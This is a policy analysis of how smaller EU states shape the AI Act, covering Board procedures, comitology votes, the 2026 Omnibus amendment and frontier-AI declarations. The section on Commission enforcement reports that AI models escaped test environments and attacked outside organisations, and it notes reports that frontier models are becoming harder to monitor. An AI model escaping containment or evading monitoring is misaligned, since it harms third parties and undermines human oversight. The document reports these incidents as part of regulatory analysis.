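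The Irish presidency may have a good explanation for restoring a clause that the other governments had removed. According to the same press report, Germany and other large states informally support the idea, so an impartial chair looking for a majority might have done the same. Barry Colfer of the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin told the newspaper that Ireland takes the role of honest broker very seriously and that its position reflects divisions across the EU. The presidency's spokesperson said it was working to reduce burdens on business while fully upholding privacy, but declined to comment on whether Ireland was an honest broker.

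An Irish withdrawal was "not on the cards", according to Tech Policy Press' *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda Is Really Set*, and would have had a limited effect. EU tax laws generally need unanimity, so Ireland could block one whatever its role in the negotiations. Ibec, Ireland's main employers' group, was still pressing the matter in December, when it wrote to Martin about its "deep concern" over a proposed EU digital tax, according to The Irish Times' *'Severe risk' proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin* (2026).

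The leaked draft would make training data easier to use, which could help every model developer. It would not change the duties to test models and reduce systemic risks. Cyprus finished the negotiations on the AI Act's amendment before Ireland took over the Council presidency.

### What became of Mistral and Aleph Alpha?

Mistral has grown under the rules that France feared would stop it. In February 2024, weeks after the ambassadors approved the Act, it announced a partnership with Microsoft and a leading model whose weights it kept private. Some members of the Parliament felt misled, because the company's supporters had presented it as an open, European alternative to the American firms. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly twice its previous value (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026).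 Samsung and the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund led the round (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). Two months later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, briefed the EU's leaders on AI in Dublin.

Aleph Alpha did not become a rival to OpenAI. According to a Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), its revenue was less than €1 million in 2023, the year Germany defended it, and it later moved from frontier models to software that helps organisations use AI. It still develops some models, and in October 2026 it released one for public administration and industry (dpa-AFX, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026). By then it had agreed to combine with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) describes a combined company with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and cites a source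 who called the deal a purchase by Cohere. In September the deal still needed regulatory approval and was due to close before the end of the year.

The AI Act probably did not cause Aleph Alpha's retreat, because the company changed course in 2024 and the duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Mistral might have grown faster without the rules, so its success does not prove they were harmless. But the prediction that they would in effect prohibit European language models was wrong.

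## What say do smaller states have in applying the rules for the most capable models?

The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises every provider of general-purpose models in the EU, including Mistral and OpenAI. Member states' governments can advise the Commission, vote on some of its detailed rules and veto others if a very large majority agrees. Smaller states therefore have a modest say over the rules and almost none over individual cases.

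Article 88 of the Act (reproduced in RGPD's *Article 88*) gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build on those models. If a Slovenian regulator finds recruitment software that ranks women lower than men and suspects that the underlying language model is at fault, it can act against the software's maker but can only ask the Commission to investigate the model. The software's maker can also complain directly to the Commission if it thinks the model's developer broke the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

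### Does central supervision help small states?

In answers to the Tweede Kamer in May 2024, the Dutch government wrote that it had pushed for EU-level supervision of general-purpose models, together with other countries that it did not name. It argued that supervising such large and complex models takes specialist knowledge and enough resources, and that it is useful to pool both. The AI Office would also cost the Dutch budget nothing. The argument for pooling is even stronger for Malta or Estonia, which would otherwise have to compete with AI companies, and with each other, for the same few specialists.

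The Dutch government was describing its own success after the fact, but its account is credible because it had asked for strong European supervision in December 2023, days after Spain's draft proposed an AI Office. In 2022, Denmark had already wanted European supervision of large or cross-border cases. So at least two smaller states gave up this power willingly.

EU data protection law shows how national supervision of AI models might have worked. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains that national authorities enforce that law and must cooperate through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead. A similar rule for AI models would have put Ireland in charge of supervising Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other small states would have depended on how strict the Irish authority was.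 Central supervision probably reduced Ireland's influence more than that of any other small state.

The drawback of central supervision is that a government that finds the Commission too lenient can do little about it. If there were 27 national supervisors, one strict authority could open a case even if the others did not. The Commission's other aims, such as attracting investment in AI and avoiding trade disputes with the United States, could also affect its judgement.

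States lost control over frontier models only to the extent that they could have used it, so a country with nobody able to test such a model lost little in practice. National authorities are better placed to supervise AI systems, because they already supervise comparable products. A Commission proposal to bring some of these systems under the AI Office led to a dispute in 2026.

### Which channels do governments still have?

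| Channel | Majority needed | Does population count? | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion of the AI Board | Consensus if possible, otherwise 14 of 27 states | No | Advice only |
| Committee vote on an implementing act | 15 states with 65% of the population, to approve or reject | Yes | A rejection blocks the draft, subject to appeal |
| Council veto of a delegated act | 20 states with 65% of the population | Yes | Stops the act |
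| Alert from the scientific panel | States have no vote | No | Can lead the Commission to investigate |

**The AI Board** is the only one of these bodies in which a small state's vote always counts as much as Germany's. Its first rules of procedure (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024) gave each state one vote, so the 22 smaller states could outvote the five largest on any question. But the Commission does not have to follow the Board's advice.

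The AI Office has no vote on the Board, but it convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, writes the minutes and chairs the sub-groups that examine specific issues. If at least three states give reasons for adding an item to the agenda, the AI Office "should" add it. The Board can also vote in writing, with a deadline as short as five working days. Silence counts as agreement, so a ministry whose only AI expert is away could be counted as supporting a document that nobody there has read.

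**Implementing acts** go to a committee of national representatives, which the Commission chairs. The committee follows the EU's "examination procedure" under Article 98, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XI* shows. It votes by the same qualified majority as the Council uses for ordinary laws. If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission adopts it. If one opposes it, the Commission can revise the draft or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually still adopt the draft.

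This makes a blocking minority much weaker than in the Council. France, Germany, Italy and Malta could have blocked the AI Act in 2023, but in the committee the same four votes would only prevent it from giving an opinion. Smaller states benefit from their numbers only when there is no qualified majority either way. If at least 14 states then oppose the draft, whatever their populations, the Commission must revise it or appeal. On appeal, only a qualified majority against the draft can stop it.

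**Delegated acts** give governments even less control. The Commission can use one to change the computing threshold of 10^25 operations, or the criteria for designating other models as posing a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 97* says that the Commission must first consult experts from each member state, but they do not vote. The Council can only object after the Commission has adopted the act.

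Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Council needs a qualified majority to object. Because it is not voting on a Commission proposal, the higher requirement of 72% of the states applies, which is 20 of 27 (0.72 × 27 = 19.44, rounded up), and those states must represent 65% of the population. The 22 smaller states are numerous enough but have only about 34% of the population. On 2023 figures, they would need Germany and either France or Italy, or any three of the five large states.

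Any eight states can prevent a veto by withholding their votes. France, Germany and Italy could do so alone, because the rule that a block needs at least four states does not apply to this kind of vote. If the Commission raised the threshold so far that few models faced the heavier duties, those three could prevent a veto even if every other government wanted one.

The Parliament can also veto a delegated act by itself, with a majority of its members, so small states that lack the votes in the Council may do better to persuade the Parliament. The Council can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, but it needs the same large majority as for a veto. The official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, so governments had not yet had a change to veto.

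The Commission selects the members of **the scientific panel** for their expertise, so the panel does not give governments a say in the same sense. Under Spain's draft of November 2023, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission would consult the Board on the number of experts and ensure fair geographical representation. The experts could not take instructions from anyone, so a government could not use a national on the panel as its representative.

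The panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Spain's draft required the Commission to inform the Board before acting on an alert, but not to ask its permission. National authorities can also ask the panel for help with their own cases, according to Marcelin. This may be more useful to a small country than a seat, since it gives access to specialists the country could not hire.

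### How did the Board handle the code of practice?

The 2025 code of practice was the most important matter on which the Act gave the Board a formal role. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The safety chapter requires providers to evaluate their models, for example through adversarial testing, and to use the results when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, according to Digital Policy Alert.

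National representatives took part in drafting the code, but they were among nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. Governments had a better opportunity to influence it afterwards, when the AI Office and the Board had to assess the code jointly.

The Commission issued a favourable opinion on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Digital Policy Alert reported that the Board would issue a separate assessment. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had contributed to the code, reported in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* that the Board had also approved it.

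None of these accounts gives a vote count or reports whether any government objected. Approval would not prove that all 27 supported the code, since the chair can declare a consensus if nobody objects. Denmark, which had supported codes of conduct for years, chaired the Board at the time, but there is no evidence that this affected the result.

Governments will have less influence over future codes because the 2026 amendment removed a possible committee vote on approving a code and left the Board able to give only an advisory opinion.

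### Why did the Board change how it chooses a chair?

Ireland chaired the AI Board's tenth meeting on 18 November 2026, where members endorsed new rules of procedure. Members will elect a chair for a two-year term, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Previously, the chair rotated with the Council presidency, starting with Hungary, Poland and Denmark. The first rules set that order only until the end of 2025 and left the Board to decide on a lasting method.

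The Commission does not explain the choice in its account, but continuity is a plausible reason. A chair serving six months may lead only two or three Board meetings. A small state that wins the election will have four times as long to build knowledge and contacts. The smaller states hold 22 of the 27 votes, so they can elect one of their own if they agree on a candidate.

Smaller states also lose the guaranteed turn as chair that rotation gave every state. Lithuania, which takes over the Council presidency in January 2027, would have been next, but it will now have to win an election to become chair. The Board expects to hold its first meeting under the new rules in early March.

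### Do small administrations have enough people?

An equal vote is less useful to a government that cannot prepare for the meetings. The AI Office's *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025) asked every government in September 2025 to nominate a technical expert and a substitute for the Board's transparency sub-group alone, so Malta had to find as many people as Germany.

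National enforcement started slowly. Member states had to choose their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin reported that seven months later the Commission's list had contacts for only eight of the 27. At least 14 of the 19 missing countries were smaller states, since there are only five large ones. The list is a rough measure of readiness, because some states may have chosen an authority without appearing on it.

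Ireland has divided the work among 15 competent authorities, according to an editorial in The Irish Times (2026). A new national AI Office, separate from the Commission's, coordinates them. The government appointed the office's chairwoman and board in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). This arrangement lets regulators use their knowledge of their own sectors, but each of the 15 needs someone who understands AI.

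The Dutch government also described AI expertise as scarce when it welcomed the Commission's AI Office in 2024, although its administration is much larger than those of most smaller states. The two countries are hard to compare because these examples do not show how many specialists each employs, and fifteen authorities could easily employ fewer in total than one well-funded regulator elsewhere.

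### How has the Commission used its powers?

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Member state governments voted on how the Commission would use its powers over the most capable models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code and weights, and to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off software that would record what the inspectors do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

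According to its preamble, the regulation follows the committee's opinion, so a qualified majority must have supported these fairly intrusive powers. The preamble does not record how each government voted. One change favoured the companies by giving them at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, compared with 14 in an earlier draft that Digital Watch described. Governments may have asked for this, but it could also have come from industry, because the Commission held a consultation on the draft.

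The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these are not enough, it can request information, test a model, order the provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn.

The Commission first used these powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

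These requests came weeks after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases".

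In October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had shared voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

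Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. But the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from developing a model. This requirement was added late in the 2023 negotiations, and it may now be one of the Commission's best arguments that the Act applies.

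The smaller states have had no visible part in these cases. None of the reports mentions a request from a national authority or an opinion from the Board. The Board discussed AI incidents on 18 November, after the Commission had sent its questions. The Board would have a more formal role if the Commission decided to test a model itself, since Spain's 2023 draft required the AI Office to consult the Board first.

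Under the July regulation, the Commission can open proceedings without a vote by the member states. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

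## How did smaller states shape the 2026 changes to the AI Act?

Cyprus, which has fewer than a million people, negotiated the 2026 amendment to the AI Act for the Council. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, taking effect six days before they would have started to apply. It also banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, but left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The final law kept most of the Council's position, but the largest concession, on machinery, met a demand from Germany.

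### Who wanted a delay?

The push to simplify EU law came from all the member states' governments. Their Budapest declaration of November 2024 called for a "simplification revolution", according to *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by EACCNY, a New York business chamber. The aim was to reduce paperwork for businesses in general.

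In June 2025, Politico reported that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, wanted to pause the AI Act because it was taking effect without common standards. Press reports that month described Czech and Polish politicians as open to a delay. All three countries had signed the 2020 paper in which 14 governments asked for a limited law.

Kristersson's complaint mainly concerned the high-risk rules. A maker of recruitment software needs technical standards to show that its product complies, whereas a developer of a general-purpose model can follow the code of practice. Pausing the whole Act would also have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start that August. It is unclear whether Sweden wanted that delay, but the duties started on time.

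The preamble to the amendment, in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives two main reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Governments themselves were responsible for the second problem. Most of the countries still missing from the Commission's list of national contacts in early 2026 were smaller states, so some of them may have helped cause the delay by being unprepared, whether or not they had asked for it.

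### What could Denmark and the Netherlands do in 2025?

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, when Denmark had six weeks of its presidency left and so little time to change the proposal. According to Dutch government answers published by the Tweede Kamer, telecoms ministers were due to debate digital simplification on 5 December but not the contents of the Omnibus, because talks on it were still under way. Denmark probably welcomed much of the proposal, since it had long wanted a shorter high-risk list and lower costs for companies.

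The Dutch answers of 2 December also set out a mid-sized state's first reactions. The government supported lighter regulation if the laws kept their original aims and did not weaken fundamental rights. Two of its three concerns were about data protection and cybersecurity incident reporting, and the third was about the AI Act. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, with a delay of at most 16 months. The Dutch government preferred one fixed date, because companies could not plan around a future Commission decision.

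The Council's negotiating mandate of March 2026 contained fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. The Dutch government had already asked for a fixed date and said it would raise the point with the other ministers. But the Parliament chose the same dates, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, so the Dutch objection was probably widely shared. The Netherlands had also asked for one date rather than two.

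The fixed dates give companies certainty but rule out earlier protection. The rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months after the original date, which was the longest delay the Commission's proposal allowed. Companies can wait until then even if the standards are ready in early 2027.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to new private customers for years without meeting the requirements. Tools intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

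In April 2026, two Dutch members of parliament following the Omnibus asked their government why this wider exemption was necessary, according to another public document of the Tweede Kamer. The exemption may matter less for software than for machines because software companies often redesign their products, but it also gives those companies a reason to avoid significant changes.

### Cyprus obtains a mandate

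Cyprus took over the presidency in January 2026. At a meeting on 25 February the ambassadors made clear that they wanted a quick agreement, and on 13 March they approved a negotiating mandate.

The governments in the Council mostly kept the Commission's proposal but made it stricter in a few places. The Commission had proposed dropping providers' duty to register systems in high-risk areas that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The Council restored this duty, which makes it easier for authorities to find companies that have exempted themselves. It also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect bias. The Parliament made both changes too.

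The Parliament adopted its position on 25 March, and the first trilogue took place the next day. The negotiators outlined their priorities and left the details to their staff, who provisionally agreed on most of the text within three weeks.

### Five questions for the ambassadors

Cyprus then had to find out what the governments would give up to settle the remaining issues. It prepared a note for the ambassadors' meeting of 22 April, numbered 8260/26, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The note was restricted, but Table.Media published a leaked copy. In it, Cyprus asked whether the governments could accept:

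- new wording for a ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material
- a compromise on AI inside products, with further concessions if necessary
- an end to the AI Office's exclusive power over systems that companies build on their own models
- less time for companies to start marking AI-generated content
- an earlier deadline for setting up national regulatory sandboxes.

The governments had already stated their preferences in March. Cyprus now wanted to know what else they could live with. On AI in products, the hardest issue, it gave them four options:

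- **Option A:** a compromise package written by the presidency, with no further changes
- **Option B:** the package, plus work on technical standards to connect the Act with existing product laws
- **Option C:** the package, plus a clearer limit on the risks that count, especially for machinery and radio equipment
- **Option D:** everything in option C, plus the transfer of some product laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation", out of the Act's direct high-risk rules.

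All four options included Cyprus's own package, so a government could reject the package but had no option to keep the March mandate as it was. This is a mild example of the power that comes with drafting. The options also let Cyprus compare 26 governments' limits on a single scale, which is useful for a presidency with a small staff.

The leak could have weakened the Council's position. If the Parliament's negotiators saw the note before the next trilogue on 28 April, they knew the governments were already considering a concession on machinery.

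Cyprus also wrote in the note that there was "no support in the Council" for a change as radical as the Parliament's proposal to transfer all the product laws, citing a meeting on 1 April and written comments. Cyprus is unlikely to have exaggerated the governments' opposition to strengthen its negotiating position, because the note was meant for the governments themselves, who would have noticed. Bertuzzi (2026) likewise reported on 23 April, in the news article *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*, that countries largely opposed the transfer but were more flexible about how the Act classifies risks.

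### Which products left the high-risk regime?

An annex to the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to some AI that affects safety. For products in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into each product's own law.

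Under Section A, for example, the manufacturer of a factory robot that uses AI to stop when a worker comes too close would have to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Under Section B, it would only have to meet whatever requirements the machinery law contains.

The Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. Cyprus warned in its note that this would largely exempt the products those laws cover from the Act's high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and lead to different rules for different sectors.

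Negotiators failed to reach a deal in late April because of this dispute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached one on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. Agence Europe's report *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* described the transfer of the machinery law as a key German demand and one of the main sticking points. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the Parliament and one of its lead negotiators, said the Parliament had wanted to transfer 12 laws but the Council had accepted only one. She denied that this was a concession only to Germany, saying that many European companies had complained about the rules for machines.

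The result was close to option D, the largest concession on Cyprus's list. Whether it makes machines less safe depends on the Commission, which must add requirements matching the Act's to the machinery law. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other products. The robot's manufacturer will then face similar duties under the machinery law, but if the Commission is late, there will be a period without them.

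The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" for all products. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, so software that shortens the wait for a lift would usually fall outside the high-risk rules. Such AI still counts if its failure would endanger people, which should limit the loss of protection.

The Commission can also stop specific requirements of the Act from applying where a product law already gives at least equal protection. In April, Cyprus proposed doing this through implementing acts, on which governments vote, but the adopted law uses delegated acts, which governments can only veto afterwards. Denmark, the Netherlands and Slovakia had been wary of giving the Commission this kind of power since 2021. The change is easy to miss because the Council of the EU still mentions implementing acts in its online timeline.

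### Who supervises a company's own AI products?

The Commission proposed that the AI Office alone should supervise most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model is an example. If another company used the same model to build recruitment software, a national authority would remain responsible.

The Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in if the AI Office took no action. Cyprus asked the governments whether they could accept this, and warned that it would require clarifying who was responsible for what. The adopted law keeps the AI Office's exclusive power, which also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including those of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

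As with the supervision of the models, Ireland probably loses the most influence, while other small administrations avoid work they may lack the specialists to do. The Dutch and Danish governments had previously favoured European supervision, but there is no evidence that either brought about this decision.

The main risk is that the AI Office might be slow or unwilling to act. If a regulator in Estonia suspects that such a chatbot breaks the Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it refuses. The Estonian regulator cannot use the AI Act to take over the case. The Parliament's version would have provided a backup, but it would also have caused some confusion over who was in charge.

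### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission's proposal did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. The Council and the Parliament each added one after a scandal in which people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make nude images.

The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system designed for this purpose. It also may not sell a system for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result unless it has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. People who use any AI system for this purpose also break the ban. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

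The second rule for companies is the most important one for general-purpose AI. The developer of a popular image generator has to show that its safeguards, such as training the system to refuse or filtering its output, are adequate against foreseeable misuse, even if it never intended its product to make such images. In this respect, the Omnibus made the Act stricter.

On the day governments approved their mandate, they were still adding an exception to let police generate child abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026). The adopted law allows such uses where national law does, and lists criminal investigations and tests of a system's safeguards as examples.

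Dutch regulators, police and prosecutors publicly welcomed the ban, and members of the GroenLinks-PvdA party had repeatedly asked their government to push for one. But the party partly credited pressure from the European Parliament. The Council and the Parliament agreed on the principle from the start of their talks, so no single smaller state's support was decisive at that stage.

### What changed for general-purpose models?

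DW's description of the amended Act as "watered-down" fits the high-risk rules better than the rules for models. The Omnibus did not change the computing threshold or the duties to document, test and secure models. It also did not delay the Commission's power to enforce those duties, which began on 2 August 2026. None of Cyprus's five questions concerned the duties, so the duties were not among the disputes that remained in April.

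The Omnibus took away some of governments' formal say over codes of practice. It also allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in their models, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data would not work.

Another change concerns who should reduce the risks when one company builds on another's AI, a question Belgium raised in 2021. A developer that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and help it will provide. The Omnibus makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Developers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. The threat of fines could be quite valuable to a company that builds recruitment software on somebody else's model, because it gives the model's developer a stronger reason to help. But the Omnibus also postponed the part of the Act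 that contains this duty until December 2027.

### Did Cyprus steer the result?

The table compares the two institutions' positions with the adopted law. The descriptions of those positions come from the Council's press release, the leaked note and Lewis Silkin's summary.

| Issue | Council mandate | Parliament's position | Adopted law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the high-risk rules | December 2027; August 2028 for products | Same | Same |
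| Product laws in Section A | Keep them there, with guidance on overlaps | Move all to Section B | Machinery moves; the others stay, with some relief |
| AI Office's power over systems built on a provider's own model | Exclusive | Not exclusive | Exclusive |
| Sexual deepfakes | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Deadline for existing systems to mark AI-generated content | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
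| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 December 2027 | Earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| Helping staff to understand AI | A task for the Commission and governments | A lighter duty for companies | A lighter duty for companies |

On two of these issues the Council and the Parliament wanted much the same thing, so Cyprus had little opportunity to influence the outcome. The Council kept most of what it wanted on product laws and the AI Office. It conceded more on the last three issues, which probably mattered less to most governments.

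The sandbox deadline was a setback for small administrations because it is four months earlier than the Council wanted. It is still a year later than in the original Act, and countries can set up a sandbox jointly.

Cyprus had most influence over the pace. The Omnibus took just over seven months from proposal to adoption, while the original Act took more than three years. But the Omnibus was much shorter, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone. Without a deal, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready.

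There is less evidence that Cyprus shaped the content. Cyprus does not appear in the governments' written comments of 2021 and 2022, so it is impossible to test whether the text moved towards an earlier Cypriot position. It may have had no strong views, or it may have expressed its views only in meetings.

In the machinery deal, the Cypriot presidency also seems to have been looking for an agreement that others could accept. Most governments opposed a general transfer of product laws, the Parliament wanted one, and Germany wanted machinery moved. Cyprus named machinery as a possible concession three weeks before the deal. It may have come up with the idea itself, but Germany's demand is a simpler explanation. On the whole, Cyprus recorded what most governments would accept and then found a concession large enough for the Parliament.

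Politicians from smaller states also negotiated for the Parliament. Its two lead negotiators were Kokalari and Michael McNamara, an Irish member, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). They did not represent their governments, and Kokalari argued for a much larger transfer of product laws than most governments wanted.

The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ambassadors cleared it on 24 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June at a meeting of employment and health ministers. The Council's minutes list statements by two smaller states, Belgium and Greece. These statements do not show that either country opposed the law, since France and Austria attached statements to the AI Act in 2024 and still voted for it.

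## What coalitions could form over future rules for frontier models?

In September 2026 the leaders of eight EU countries, six of them smaller states, signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. If their governments voted together in the Council, they could block a law that weakened the AI Act's rules for these models. To pass stricter rules, they would need many more allies. Germany's vote would matter a lot in both cases.

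### Who signed the September call?

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call on 21 September, around the start of the UN General Assembly's meetings in New York. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It calls on:

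- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation
- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents
- UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Leaders of 20 countries and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed at the launch. The smaller EU states among them were Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia and the mid-sized Netherlands. Germany and Spain also signed.

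France joined the call on 23 September. Two days later the list had 26 countries, but not Italy, Poland, the United Kingdom, the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Perspektif's report does not name all the newcomers, so they may include other smaller EU states. It also notes that von der Leyen's signature does not mean every EU country supports the call.

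A missing signature may not mean much. Sweden was the only Nordic country absent at the launch, but it had held a general election eight days earlier and may have been waiting for a new government.

Ireland's signature is more surprising, because the country hosts the European headquarters of several companies that the testing would affect. Its government says it supports stronger international controls, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). Micheál Martin signed during Ireland's Council presidency, but only on behalf of Ireland.

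### How far do the declarations go beyond the Act?

A smaller group signed a second text in Paris on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries, of which only Finland, France and the Netherlands are in the EU. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the talks. Two of the nine companies, Black Forest Labs and Domyn, are from Germany and Italy, whose governments are not listed.

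| Subject | AI Act, for models with systemic risk | September call | Paris Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Providers must evaluate their models, but need no permission to release them | Mandatory before release | A common framework for evaluation |
| Outside evaluators | Allowed, not required | Independent evaluation, with enough access to assess risks | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
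| Test results | Available to the authorities on request | Transparent safety protocols | Non-sensitive findings published in a standard format |
| Serious incidents | Reported to the AI Office | Reports shared between governments | Rapid alerts between companies and governments |
| Shutting a model down | The Commission can have a model withdrawn | Not mentioned | Developers install shutdown mechanisms, including for training and internal use |
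| International body | None | UN members explore one | Signatories explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None | None |

The call adds less on the timing of tests than it seems to, because one of the Act's recitals already says providers should evaluate a model mainly before its first release. The call differs more from the Act on who does the testing. Negotiators dropped outside audits in 2023, and the recital allows either internal or external testers. The 2025 code of practice is voluntary, and companies that follow it should use qualified outside evaluators except in some cases, such as when a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

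The call is vague about who would make the tests mandatory. It addresses the demand to companies, which can't impose a legal duty on themselves, so a government could sign it and later argue that the code of practice is enough.

The Paris Declaration goes further than the Act on publishing test results and on shutdown mechanisms. It also contains a promise by governments to offer whistleblowers safe channels, and a recognition that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. But it is noticeably weaker on outside evaluation than the September call. Developers agreed to support such evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which would allow a company to carry on as before. The companies almost certainly found this version easier to accept than a strict duty, and France may have too.

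### Could the Council require outside evaluation?

If the Commission proposed requiring an outside evaluation of every model with systemic risk before release, the Council could adopt the proposal with the Parliament under the ordinary rule of 15 states representing 65% of the population. The table below shows how governments might vote, inferred from the September call, the 2023 dispute over foundation models and the 2025 debate about delaying the Act. The population shares are rounded Council figures for 2023, which have changed only slightly since.

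| Group | States | Number | Share of population (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely supporters: signed the call at its launch and did not publicly oppose binding rules in 2023 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | 7 | 19.0 |
| Uncertain: backed the call but opposed binding rules in 2023 | France, Germany | 2 | 33.8 |
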